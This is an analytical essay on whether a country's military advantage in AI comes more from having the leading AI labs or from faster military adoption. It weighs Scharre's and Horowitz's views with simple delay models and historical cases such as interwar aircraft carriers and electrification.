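# Leading AI Labs or Faster Adoption: What Gives a Country Military Advantage in AI

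## What is being compared: leading AI labs and military adoption

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and armed forces have to work out how to use them. The leading companies, or labs, are American, and Chinese labs are some months behind. Analysts disagree about how much this lead matters in war. Some expect the countries with the best models to gain the military advantage, while others focus on how quickly and how well a military adopts AI. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (October 2025), the forecaster Nuño Sempere discussed the issue with Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre said that forces in an active war get real feedback on what works, which is much harder to get in peacetime. Sempere asked whether he would therefore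 give much less weight to which countries have the top labs.

### Lab lead, adoption and advantage

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models existing at a given time. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes frontier models as able to plan, reason and coordinate across many kinds of mental work, unlike narrow applications such as image recognition. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, counted about eighteen frontier models released by the leading labs in eight months, or roughly one every two weeks.

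A country's lab lead is how far its best AI developers are ahead of another country's, usually measured in months. If Chinese labs are six months behind, the best Chinese model now does about what the best American model did six months ago. That figure describes how models perform in tests, and soldiers may see none of the difference, since a military has to obtain a capability before it can use it. The access gap is the time between a capability first existing anywhere and a given military being able to obtain it. This gap can be short even for a country with no leading lab, because its military may be able to buy or download a model, and it can be long for a country with the best labs if a company and its government disagree about the terms of use.

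Adoption means putting a technology into regular use, including the changes in training, organisation and tactics that make it useful. Buying the technology is easier than making those changes. Scharre, speaking to the podcast 80,000 Hours later in 2025, compared it to a chief executive buying every employee a chatbot subscription and telling them to start using it. The business changes only when people find out by experiment what the chatbot is good for. The adoption lag is the time between a military being able to obtain a capability and having it in regular use. The access gap and the adoption lag together make up the delay between a capability's first appearance and its regular use by a particular force. Adoption results in fielded capability, which is what forces can do with AI in operations, as opposed to what models can do in tests.

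Military advantage is harder to define, because it exists only against a particular opponent and for a particular task. A tool that doubles the speed of one army's planning gives it no edge over an army with the same tool. The war between the United States and Iran in early 2026 shows how much advantage depends on the task. The US military made more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days and dominated the skies. Over the same period, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, and its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft. When Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) appeared that June, the Iranian government was still in place and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz. The United States was far better than Iran at hitting targets from the air, but this did not enable it to open the strait.

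An advantage can also shrink because opponents adapt, even if no one's models get worse. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes US Marines who got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes or posing as trees. In Ukraine, both armies have used inflatable and plywood decoys, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. Benchmark scores therefore do little to predict how a system will perform against people trying to defeat it.

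### What armed forces use AI for

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls AI a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of an economy and changes it slowly, as electricity did. He thinks it is a mistake to look for the AI equivalent of the nuclear weapon or the stealth bomber. In the same discussion, ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, sorts the military uses of AI into three groups: insight, autonomy and decision support. These uses differ considerably in how much they depend on the leading labs.

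Insight means intelligence analysis, such as Joshi's example of using AI to find all the Russian tanks in satellite images. The usual tool is computer vision, a type of model that learns to recognise set categories of object in pictures. It is older and much narrower than a frontier model. The US military's Maven system, in development since 2017 and now run on Palantir software, has relied mainly on computer vision models, which did not have to come from a frontier lab. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Steckler cites, credits computer vision with raising the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000.

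Autonomy is the ability of a vehicle or weapon to do part of its job with little or no human control. Joshi's main case is terminal guidance on drones in Ukraine. The pilot picks a target, and if jamming cuts the radio link, onboard software keeps the drone heading for it. This software has to run on a processor small enough for the drone to carry and cheap enough to lose. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, provides guidance modules for $300 per drone. A frontier model is no use here. Steckler reports that on hardware of this size, reasoning models take far longer to decide than combat allows, and even the best object-detection models do about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Running the model elsewhere and sending the answers by radio would make the drone depend on the link that the enemy is jamming. Contracts can also impose limits. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon,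 according to The Cipher Brief, gives access to its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons, sensors or the equipment that troops use in the field.

Decision support covers planning and coordination, which militaries call command and control. Joshi described how US headquarters had helped Ukraine combine Russian phone records, satellite images and radar returns into a single picture, which commanders used to act faster than the other side. Joshi expects any transformative effect of AI to show up here. Frontier models also fit best here, since staff work consists largely of reading, summarising, comparing options and writing orders, and a headquarters usually has power and a network connection. Maven again gives a rough measure of their effect. After engineers added Claude, the frontier model of the American lab Anthropic, to streamline the operators' work, the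 number of targets processed rose from 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to the same official. That figure doesn't measure whether they were the right targets or whether striking them helped to win anything. Not every task in this group needs a frontier model. The work for Ukraine began about three years before Joshi described it, well before any of today's frontier models existed.

These boundaries may blur, as Pruet and colleagues observe that general systems are increasingly taking over specialised functions. Developers are already trying to combine a drone's camera images with language-based reasoning so that the drone can tell a working tank from a wreck, though Steckler finds that such systems are still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. If they become small and fast enough to run on drones, autonomy will also depend more on what the frontier labs produce.

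Joshi's groups also leave out research and cyber operations, where the newest general models matter a great deal. As examples of research, Horowitz mentioned in the ChinaTalk discussion materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, batteries good enough for directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and sensors that find submarines. AI might help develop any of these, but it is hard to know in advance which, or when. As a general-purpose technology, AI also has an indirect effect, because a richer and more advanced economy can pay for a stronger military. Horowitz considers it unclear whether the returns to national security rise in proportion to how advanced a country's AI is.

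### Who has what in late 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier at the end of November 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The American labs mostly keep their models proprietary, so customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers back but never hold the model itself. The United States also has a massive advantage in compute, according to Scharre on 80,000 Hours. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that labs need to train and run models.

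Gul estimates that dozens of Chinese companies have competitive models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also maintain their own families of models. Another is Meituan, a food-delivery company, which in June 2026 released a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Overall, Chinese labs are some months behind American ones. They can close part of the gap by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of that model's ability.

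The Chinese labs do lead in open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Open-weight models appeal to a military because it can download them without asking anyone, run them on its own machines with no outside connection, and keep them even if the developer later objects. The developer's adversaries can do the same. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

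Ukraine, Russia and Israel are useful to the comparison because all three have fought large wars in the 2020s without having a lab at the frontier. Ukraine and Russia each produce millions of unmanned systems a year. Both have fitted drones with small Nvidia Jetson processors, which Russia obtains on the grey market, according to Steckler. China is nearly the reverse case. Its labs are close to the frontier, but its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), last fought a major war in 1979. The United States has the leading labs and has also carried out recent military operations. The Atlantic Council lists US uses of AI in Venezuela and Iran as confirmed.

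### The two positions

People who put the labs first think that AI is improving so fast, across so many kinds of thinking, that a small lead can grow into a very large one. According to Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the technology executive Alex Wang believe that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, will be a Manhattan Project moment that changes war forever. On this view, the country whose labs get there first can use the system to speed up its science, its weapons design and its work on still better AI, leaving a rival that started only months behind facing capabilities it cannot counter. Pruet and colleagues give a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. A decade later, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and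 submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and depend on staying hidden, might no longer be hard to find. In its strongest form, the argument is that a lab lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let one actor overcome all rivals, whatever they do. In a more modest version, a lead is useful but falls well short of that. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Cipher Brief, said around the time of a May 2026 summit in Beijing that China was willing to discuss AI with the United States because the United States was in the lead.

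People who put adoption first expect the main rivals to have roughly the same AI, and think the difference will lie in how their forces use it. Scharre holds that a lead of months counts for little when militaries take years to absorb a technology. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that a technical breakthrough and its adoption by a government are separate events. He worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs but the US government would be slow to adopt them, while China would get there later but adopt faster. Under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, as Steckler summarises it, the speed of adoption depends on organisational change as well as money. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states gain a transformative military advantage through their capacity to spread a technology, and that inventing it is not enough. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made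 the same point to Pruet and colleagues with the image of a person sitting down to a feast with their jaw wired shut. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data, connects them to command systems and is willing to use them in real work.

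## The case for adoption: comparing two delays

Speaking to 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Scharre supposed that the leading US labs are six to twelve months ahead of the leading Chinese ones. But he said the US military is "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and maybe more like ten. He concluded that a one-year lead in the labs then "means nothing", and that the real competition is over adoption.

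Scharre gave these round figures in conversation, but he has held the underlying view for some time. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, an earlier interview from when ChatGPT still counted as a cutting-edge breakthrough, he said that AI spreads so rapidly that the playing field is very level. He doubts that algorithms can give a country a lasting edge, because they are so hard to keep secret. He also objects to calling the rivalry an arms race. Academics use that term for above-normal defence spending by two competing countries, and Bloomberg estimated that AI made up only about 1 percent of the US defence budget.

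Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, reaches much the same conclusion. Dotterrer uses the term "idea fluidity" to describe how the main algorithmic ideas cross borders within weeks or months through open publications and model releases. Since nobody can hoard these ideas, the advantage goes to whoever fields an available capability fastest. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo, which the Secretary of Defense signed on 9 January 2026, similarly describes adoption rates as "decisive variables". The memo also calls for the military to be able to replace components "at commercial velocity", as Singh notes in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*.

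Scharre compares America's twelve-month lead with its sixty-month lag in adopting AI. The lead is much shorter, but China's forces also need time to adopt AI, and whether the lead matters depends partly on how long they take.

### Adding the delays

In a simple model, the age of the technology a military regularly uses is its access gap plus its adoption lag. Suppose country A has the best labs and its military can obtain their models immediately, so its access gap is zero. Country B's military can obtain the same capability eight months later. The table shows three cases with invented numbers.

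| Case | Age of A's fielded technology | Age of B's fielded technology | Who has newer technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| B adopts faster | 0 + 60 = 60 months | 8 + 48 = 56 months | B, by 4 months |
| Both adopt slowly | 0 + 60 = 60 months | 8 + 60 = 68 months | A, by 8 months |
| Both adopt quickly | 0 + 6 = 6 months | 8 + 6 = 14 months | A, by 8 months |

When B adopts faster, its forces end up with newer technology despite its weaker labs, which is the outcome Scharre has in mind. When the two lags are equal, A keeps its full eight-month lead, whether the lags are six months or five years. In this model, only the difference between the two lags affects A's lead.

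Scharre does not say that China adopts faster, which weakens the argument. He told 80,000 Hours that it is not clear who has the advantage in adoption, and that the United States and China are probably more evenly matched in institutions than in computing hardware or talent. If they adopt AI equally fast, the American lead stays the same under the additive model.

Long lags do matter in another way, since they leave more room for the two countries to differ. Suppose each country's lag is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 120 months, independently of the other's. With no lab lead, A would have the newer technology half the time. An eight-month lead raises that to about 62 percent, and a twelve-month lead to 68 percent. Now suppose each lag is between six and twelve months. The lags can then differ by at most six months, so an eight-month lead always puts A ahead. On these assumptions,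 a lead of several months gives a modest advantage when both countries adopt slowly and a reliable one when both adopt quickly. This supports Scharre's instinct that long lags make a lead less important, but it falls well short of showing that a lead "means nothing".

Some evidence, much of it indirect, suggests that the lags differ. Dotterrer describes China's policy of military-civil fusion as designed to bring commercial techniques into military use faster, and cites Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who also sees China's progress as a matter of adoption more than technology. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* likewise argues that China's advantage lies in deploying new technology rapidly and at scale. But its examples, such as factory robots, autonomous vehicles and eldercare, are civilian, and an army may adopt technology much more slowly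 than its country's factories do. Scharre thinks the PLA might take more risks with untested systems, because it feels behind or because the order comes from Xi Jinping. But the Chinese officers he has talked to were sceptical of AI and wanted to keep control over it, much like their American counterparts. None of this evidence provides an estimate of the PLA's lag in months, which the additive model requires.

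Dotterrer does give a reason to expect any difference in adoption to last. Algorithms spread, but the skill of fitting a general model to a particular military problem is largely tacit and specific to the organisation that has it. A country can download a rival's model without learning how the rival's staff officers use it. Gaps in access may therefore shrink over time while differences in adoption persist.

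### When absorption is the limit

In the additive model, technologies enter a pipeline and come out years later in the same order. This is reasonable for a weapon whose designers choose its electronics early in a long development programme, but it fits software less well. A headquarters that has spent five years preparing to use language models will probably install the best one it can get, rather than one that is five years old.

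A bottleneck model comes closer to this. In this model, fielded capability is the lesser of what is available and what the organisation can absorb. Suppose that A's labs offer a capability of 100 on some scale and B's labs offer 90, but each military can absorb only 40. Both field 40, so A's lead gives its forces no advantage. If B's military learned to absorb 50, it would field more than A's despite having weaker labs. A's lead helps its forces only when they can absorb more than 90, and they get its full benefit only when they can absorb 100.

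Most of what Scharre says about armed forces fits this second model better than the first. The barriers he lists include slow procurement, commanders who have not yet imagined fighting in a new way, and service members' attachment to their occupations. His best example is how the Air Force and the Army use drones. The Air Force calls the people who fly its Reapers pilots, and they wear flight suits and sit in a sort of cockpit on the ground. The Army uses basically the same technology, from the same company, but gives the job to enlisted soldiers and calls them operators. The Army adopted automated take-off and landing earlier and has been more open to having one person control several aircraft. But it has fixed ideas too, and during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan it sent its drone operators overseas while Air Force crews flew from bases in the United States. Both services could get the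 same technology, so the differences in how they used it came from the services themselves.

The limit can also be physical, as it is for small drones. Dotterrer points out that ships, aircraft and forward bases also need models that run on their own hardware, because they often have a poor connection to the cloud or none.

Scharre's conclusion therefore requires either that the two militaries' adoption lags differ by more than the lab lead, so that adoption decides who is ahead, or that the leading country's forces are limited by their ability to absorb AI. His evidence for the second premise is much stronger. He leaves open which military adopts faster, but he gives good reasons to think that the US military cannot use most of what the labs already offer.

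Even so, the military's ability to absorb new AI is probably not the limit everywhere. The number of targets processed rose fivefold after engineers added Claude to Maven, which suggests that Maven's users could absorb more than their earlier tools supplied. A single figure of five or ten years for the whole US military hides this variation. The military may need many years to start using a new type of system, but only weeks to swap in a better model afterwards.

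Dotterrer describes the Pentagon's directive to integrate commercial models within thirty days of public release. The same distinction applies here. Meeting the directive would cut the delay before a new model is installed to about a month, but full adoption would still take longer.

### What makes a lead worth more

Shorter lags make a lead more valuable, even if they shorten equally on both sides. In the bottleneck model, this is because forces that absorb more can use more of what their labs produce. In the additive model, the lead stays at eight months, but it arrives sooner and gives the rival less warning. If A's labs achieve a capability today and the lag is 60 months, A's forces have it in regular use five years from now. B's labs match it in eight months, which leaves B 52 months to study its own version and prepare countermeasures before it meets the capability in the field. With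 a lag of six months, A's forces are using the capability two months before B's labs have it.

The delay also matters if a war comes soon. Scharre notes that Xi has directed the PLA to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027. With a five-year lag, a lead that American labs hold in December 2026 would not reach US forces until December 2031. Each side would fight a war before then with whatever it had already adopted, and today's lead would have little effect on the result.

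Faster progress raises the value of each month. Dotterrer reports that algorithms are becoming about three times as efficient each year, so the compute needed for a given result falls to a third. At that rate, eight months of progress roughly halves the compute. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, eight months would cut it to about a fifth. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that AI's effect on geopolitics will depend on this trajectory. He writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier labs expect models to keep improving predictably with scale. If they are right, superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive in three to five years. A military with a five-year lag would by then be getting used to the models of 2026. But where absorption is the limit, faster progress only adds to the stock of things that the forces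 cannot yet use, without increasing fielded capability.

A short lead can be important because some capabilities appear at a threshold. Usually, eight months of progress makes a system somewhat better at a job that the rival's system can also do. But sometimes a system goes from failing at a job to doing it reliably, and the rival has nothing comparable for eight months. Breaking into a well-defended computer network might be such a job, and Scharre makes an exception for cyber operations, where he expects AI to have dramatic effects much sooner than in the physical world. A country that can choose when to act may gain a lot from an eight-month lead, but a country waiting to be attacked may not benefit, because the attack could come after the rival has caught up.

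The last condition is denial of access. In the examples so far, B obtains the capability after eight months. If A could keep it from B for two years, the totals would be 60 months for A and 72 for B, even with B's faster adoption, and A's technology would be a year newer. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Dotterrer observes that the physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because others could not get the enriched uranium or the precision equipment. AI chips are commercial goods and are much harder to withhold.

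Models that anyone can query are even harder to protect. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that adversaries do not need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can extract the logic of the publicly released models those systems are built on. This is a weakness of the thirty-day directive, since the thirty days begin at public release, when rivals can also start distilling the model.

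That could change if labs stopped releasing their best work. Scharre allows that labs might "go dark", publishing less and guarding their methods as pharmaceutical companies do, and that algorithms might then become a source of advantage. Anthropic took a step in this direction in April 2026, when it said that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release (Sempere, 2026). Outsiders cannot distil a model that they cannot query, although they may still steal it or arrive at the same methods on their own. Withholding a model also helps the home military only if that military has access its rivals lack, and a company's decision not to release the model does not guarantee that.

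### How a lead can change the lag

Both models treat the lead and the lag as separate, but each can affect the other. Better AI models could make integration faster. Much of the work of adopting AI is connecting it to old software, converting data between formats, testing the result and writing instructions for users. A model that codes well can do part of this, and a more general model may need less tailoring. Suppose that in the first case in the table, better models cut A's lag from 60 months to 50 while B's stayed at 48. A's forces would then have technology six months newer than B's, instead of four months older. This is only a guess about how the effect might work, and B would get similar help once it had similar models. The gain would also be limited to the technical part of the job, since better code does little to change promotion rules or an officer's attachment to flying.

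Rapid progress may also lengthen the lag. Dotterrer describes a continuous problem of adapting each new generation of models to the hardware that military forces use in the field. If new models arrive faster than a military can test them, it has to keep interrupting adoption or skip some generations. Skipping them saves effort but gives up part of the labs' lead.

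## What earlier military technologies suggest

Scharre's figure of five to ten years is a rough estimate, and nobody has one for the PLA. The dates are firmer for earlier technologies. Scholars have traced how armed forces adopted aircraft carriers, electricity and nuclear weapons, and it is fairly clear who came first in each case and who gained the most.

### Cost and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that how far and how fast a new way of fighting spreads depends on its cost and on the organisational change it demands. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Cost mostly means the unit price of the hardware, though innovations that draw on commercial technology also spread faster. Organisational change is harder to measure. Horowitz looks at whether an innovation disrupts what a military sees as its main job, and whether it threatens the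 status of the military's elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

Expensive innovations favour rich countries, but innovations that require major changes in doctrine and organisation can work against them, because large bureaucracies are inflexible and smaller actors can move faster, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book. Carrier warfare requires both heavy spending and major organisational change, and most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The organisational barrier also affected which armed groups adopted suicide bombing. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long done well with other methods, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

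On this theory, a first mover's advantage lasts only until others can adopt the same technology. It should be short for commercial technology and long for expensive, purely military technology such as stealth aircraft. The inventor may also gain less than a country that finds a better use for the invention. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of mid-nineteenth-century Europe, where every country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to project power quickly. Moving first can also be a handicap. When Britain introduced the dreadnought, a new type of battleship, it made its own large fleet obsolete. Germany had less to replace, and although it was weaker at first, it gained on Britain.

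The 2018 article applies the theory to AI. Training an advanced algorithm takes expensive hardware, but the finished algorithm needs much less computing power to run and can spread like other software. Horowitz expects military AI to spread quickly and give first movers little advantage if it derives from commercial AI. If the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart, rivals will have to steal the technology or work it out from what they can observe, so a lead will last longer. Horowitz's main candidate for such a use was battle management, in which algorithms coordinate a whole operation at machine speed.

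That example looks weaker in 2026. Maven's operators already use Claude, a general commercial model, for part of a headquarters' work, and rivals can obtain models only months behind it. Coordinating a battle at machine speed is a bigger job and may still need secret military research. But so far, the scenario in which the technology spreads quickly looks more likely.

Some uses of AI require much more organisational change than others. Software that searches drone footage is fairly easy to adopt, since it threatens nobody's career and leaves the services working much as before. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz contrasts this with a move from small numbers of crewed fighters to swarms of cheap drones, with one pilot overseeing many aircraft, which he thinks would be extremely disruptive for the US military. He also cites the US Navy's tests of the X-47B,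 a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it autonomously. The Navy could have developed an armed, stealthy aircraft from it, but instead bought a refuelling drone to support its crewed jets. Horowitz concludes that even if the United States, China and Russia end up with similar basic AI, how they use it will matter most. He limits this conclusion to narrow AI, excluding artificial general intelligence.

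### Aircraft carriers between the wars

Horowitz warns that the United States could repeat the experience of Britain's Royal Navy, which invented the aircraft carrier and then fell behind in using it. In 1917 a British pilot landed a biplane on HMS Furious while the ship was under way. HMS Argus, which Forces News calls the first true carrier, followed in 1918. Britain did little to guard its lead, and in late 1917 it sent the design of its first purpose-built carrier to the United States, according to van Tol's *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997). *War on the Waves*, in Military Strategy Magazine, notes that the British, American and Japanese navies then had similar technical opportunities but differed in their capacity to exploit them.

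Britain's most damaging decision was to merge the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force (RAF) in April 1918. The aviators who had been experimenting with carrier strikes moved to a service where promotion depended on believing in strategic bombing. The RAF also controlled aircraft purchases, and it consistently opposed bigger air groups on carriers because planes for the navy came out of the same budget as its bombers. Ambitious naval officers had better routes to the top than flying, and the navy had no senior champions of aviation. By 1939, according to the Maritime Foundation's *The role of the aircraft carrier*, the navy's older aircraft were barely adequate and its newer ones were inadequate.

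The navy's early start caused further trouble. It had built four carriers before anyone understood sustained carrier operations, and it could not afford to replace them. The limits of these ships shaped the design of the navy's aircraft and its ideas about how to use aircraft, and van Tol therefore describes the navy as "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". Wartime experience also had drawbacks. The navy had learned in the First World War that aircraft were for finding the enemy fleet and directing the guns of battleships, and this idea was so clear that few officers questioned it.

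The US Navy kept its aircraft. In 1921 it gained a Bureau of Aeronautics, which had its own money for engines and landing gear, and Admiral William Moffett ran the bureau from then until 1933. A 1925 law required the captains of carriers to be aviators, which gave young pilots a career to aim for. The Naval War College was simulating carrier battles in war games long before the fleet had carriers to test the ideas. Captain Joseph Reeves, who led the college's tactics department, concluded from the games that striking power depended on the number of aircraft in the air. In 1925 Moffett gave him command of the experimental carrier Langley, where he worked out how to launch and land more of them. The college then used data from the exercises to update the rules of its games. The navy was therefore adapting while it waited for the ships, so part of its adoption lag overlapped with its access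 gap. The same is possible with AI if a military can rehearse with simulations or weaker models.

Japan was also a rising naval power, with a vast ocean to cross and less invested in battleships. Its navy accepted many casualties in training to see what worked. In December 1941 its carriers attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

Van Tol thinks money and industry held Britain back as well as organisation, since it could not replace its ships, and its aircraft makers were weaker. The Americans were also lucky. The large carriers Lexington and Saratoga would have been battle cruisers without a naval treaty, and in 1927 a navy board recommended five small carriers of a design that later proved unsatisfactory. A US officer, Henry Mustin, was describing carrier aircraft as a striking force by 1917, but even the US Navy did not achieve mature carrier warfare until 1944. Some of that delay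 was technical, because the bombs of the 1920s could not sink large warships, and better organisation could only prepare the navy for better weapons.

Much the same thing happened after the Second World War. British engineers invented the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and an optical landing aid, which together made the modern carrier possible, and the US Navy quickly adopted them, as Hone and Friedman describe in *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*.

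### Electricity and the importance of industry

A carrier is a single weapon with a few uses, so it is an awkward model for a general-purpose technology. Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher at Google's AI lab DeepMind, use electricity instead in *Engines of power* (2023). They call the way such a technology changes armed forces a "general-purpose military transformation". The technology makes many small improvements across a military and raises the productivity of the factories that supply it, but most of the effect takes decades to appear. In their view, a military has not adopted electricity just by buying a dynamo. They also propose that a general-purpose technology favours militaries with strong links to a broad civilian industry in that technology, which contradicts Horowitz's expectation that commercial technology will narrow the gaps between countries.

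People at the time expected electric weapons, and one magazine in 1911 imagined wars in 1950 in which invisible currents would set off the enemy's ammunition. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, electric gun-firing, telephones and radio, and these spread slowly. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the Royal Navy had wireless sets by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

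Armed forces depended on civilians for much of what they needed to use electricity. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, when private industry offered about $100 for similar skills. The army preferred direct current for its coastal forts while industry was moving to alternating current, but it eventually switched because separate systems cost too much. Electric motors also made mass production easier, and during the Second World War American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

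Ding and Dafoe test the proposition about industry by comparing Britain with Russia. In 1904, during its war with Japan, the Russian military jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. It had also trained scientists, subsidised electrical companies and built electric mines that Japan sent a delegation to study. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical company. It imported components such as high-voltage transformers, which its own industry could not make when war cut off the supply. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could follow the Russians' orders, partly because the Russians lacked the skills to encrypt them, and took 100,000 prisoners.

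Russia was generally poorer, so electricity may not have been the problem. Ding and Dafoe check this by looking at submarines, which appeared in the same period but were not a general-purpose technology. Russia did much better with them. It had 18 before the war, and one class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, compared with 15 sunk by British submarines there. A small group of specialists could run a good submarine force, whereas electrifying an army took skilled people everywhere. The comparison is clever, but it covers only two countries and one general-purpose technology, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case.

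Both sides of the argument about AI can use this history. Being first to jam radios brought Russia no lasting advantage, which supports the case for putting adoption first. But the military's efforts alone were not enough for Russia to adopt electricity, and a country with leading AI labs will often have a broad AI industry too. Ding and Dafoe think that a wide base of AI engineers matters more than star researchers or cutting-edge capabilities. The United States may therefore gain less from its labs' months-long lead than from the people and companies around those labs. A country that relies on open-weight models may struggle to replace its chips if imports stop, a shortage like those Russia faced in wartime.

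Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the advances of the early 2010s, its full military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear. They mention evidence that such delays have become shorter with each new technology. Their estimate is for use across a whole military, and single applications can matter much sooner, as radio did in 1904. Maven's success with Claude is consistent with their theory, and another twenty years of slow change in the rest of the US military would be too.

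### Spreading a technology against inventing it

In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues more broadly that countries gain economic power by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy faster than their rivals, and that who invents it matters less. Germany had the best chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by applying machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding attributes this faster spread to "skill infrastructure", the schools and training systems that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

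In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) told a US congressional commission that his argument concerns economic growth and applies less to other sources of influence such as military power, where analysts may be right to put innovation first. But he added that a military could field an advanced system first and still be slow to adopt it throughout its branches. He also noted that innovation and adoption often go together, since the country that pioneers a method has a head start in spreading it. The claim about economies rests on three industrial revolutions and a statistical comparison of many countries, while the military version has much less evidence behind it, mainly the study of electricity.

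Reviewers raised other problems in a 2025 roundtable on Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues). Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, found the thesis persuasive about the past but hard to use, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and few politicians plan decades ahead. Ding replied that researchers can get some early indication from patents, and that leaders can at least learn from the thesis what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers. David Kang argued that Japan, unlike China, had been too small to overtake the United States. Ding answered that Japan's economy had reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65 percent.

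An army can adopt a tool widely and still use it badly. The historian Victor Seow wanted more attention to maintenance. He recalled a Russian story in which a craftsman comes home from abroad with a warning that the army is ruining its muskets by cleaning them with brick dust, but dies before the message reaches the tsar.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raised the hardest question about AI, which is whether it might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Electrification was slow partly because electricians were scarce. If AI models can do much of the work of installing and adapting AI, a country may need fewer engineers to spread it, and having the best models would help more than Ding's history implies. Ding's reply does not address this question.

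### Weapons that are hard to copy

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for the view that leading labs matter most. *The Diffusion of Military Power* describes them as very expensive but organisationally easy to adopt. Even a crude bomb is so powerful that a state can benefit from it without rebuilding its armed forces around it. The cost stopped most countries from building one, and the bomb widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. But the United States held its monopoly for only four years before the Soviet Union, helped by espionage, tested its own bomb in 1949. Weapons programmes have also become cheaper as knowledge has spread and more scientists have gained experience.

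*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that weapons have become so complex that a rising country can no longer catch up cheaply by copying the leader, even with globalisation and cyber-espionage. This contradicts what scholars have often assumed. The article compares Imperial Germany, which managed to build a battleship comparable to the Dreadnought, with China, which the Gillis thought was struggling to match American jet fighters.

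Complexity protects the leader because plans leave out much of the know-how needed to build a weapon. For a modern aircraft, that know-how is largely tacit and spread among many people. In an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli listed mistakes that can ruin a weapon, such as impurities in a turbine blade or cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter. Good parts can also fail in combination. China had been working on one type of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests when he spoke. In a reply to critics, The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis add that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

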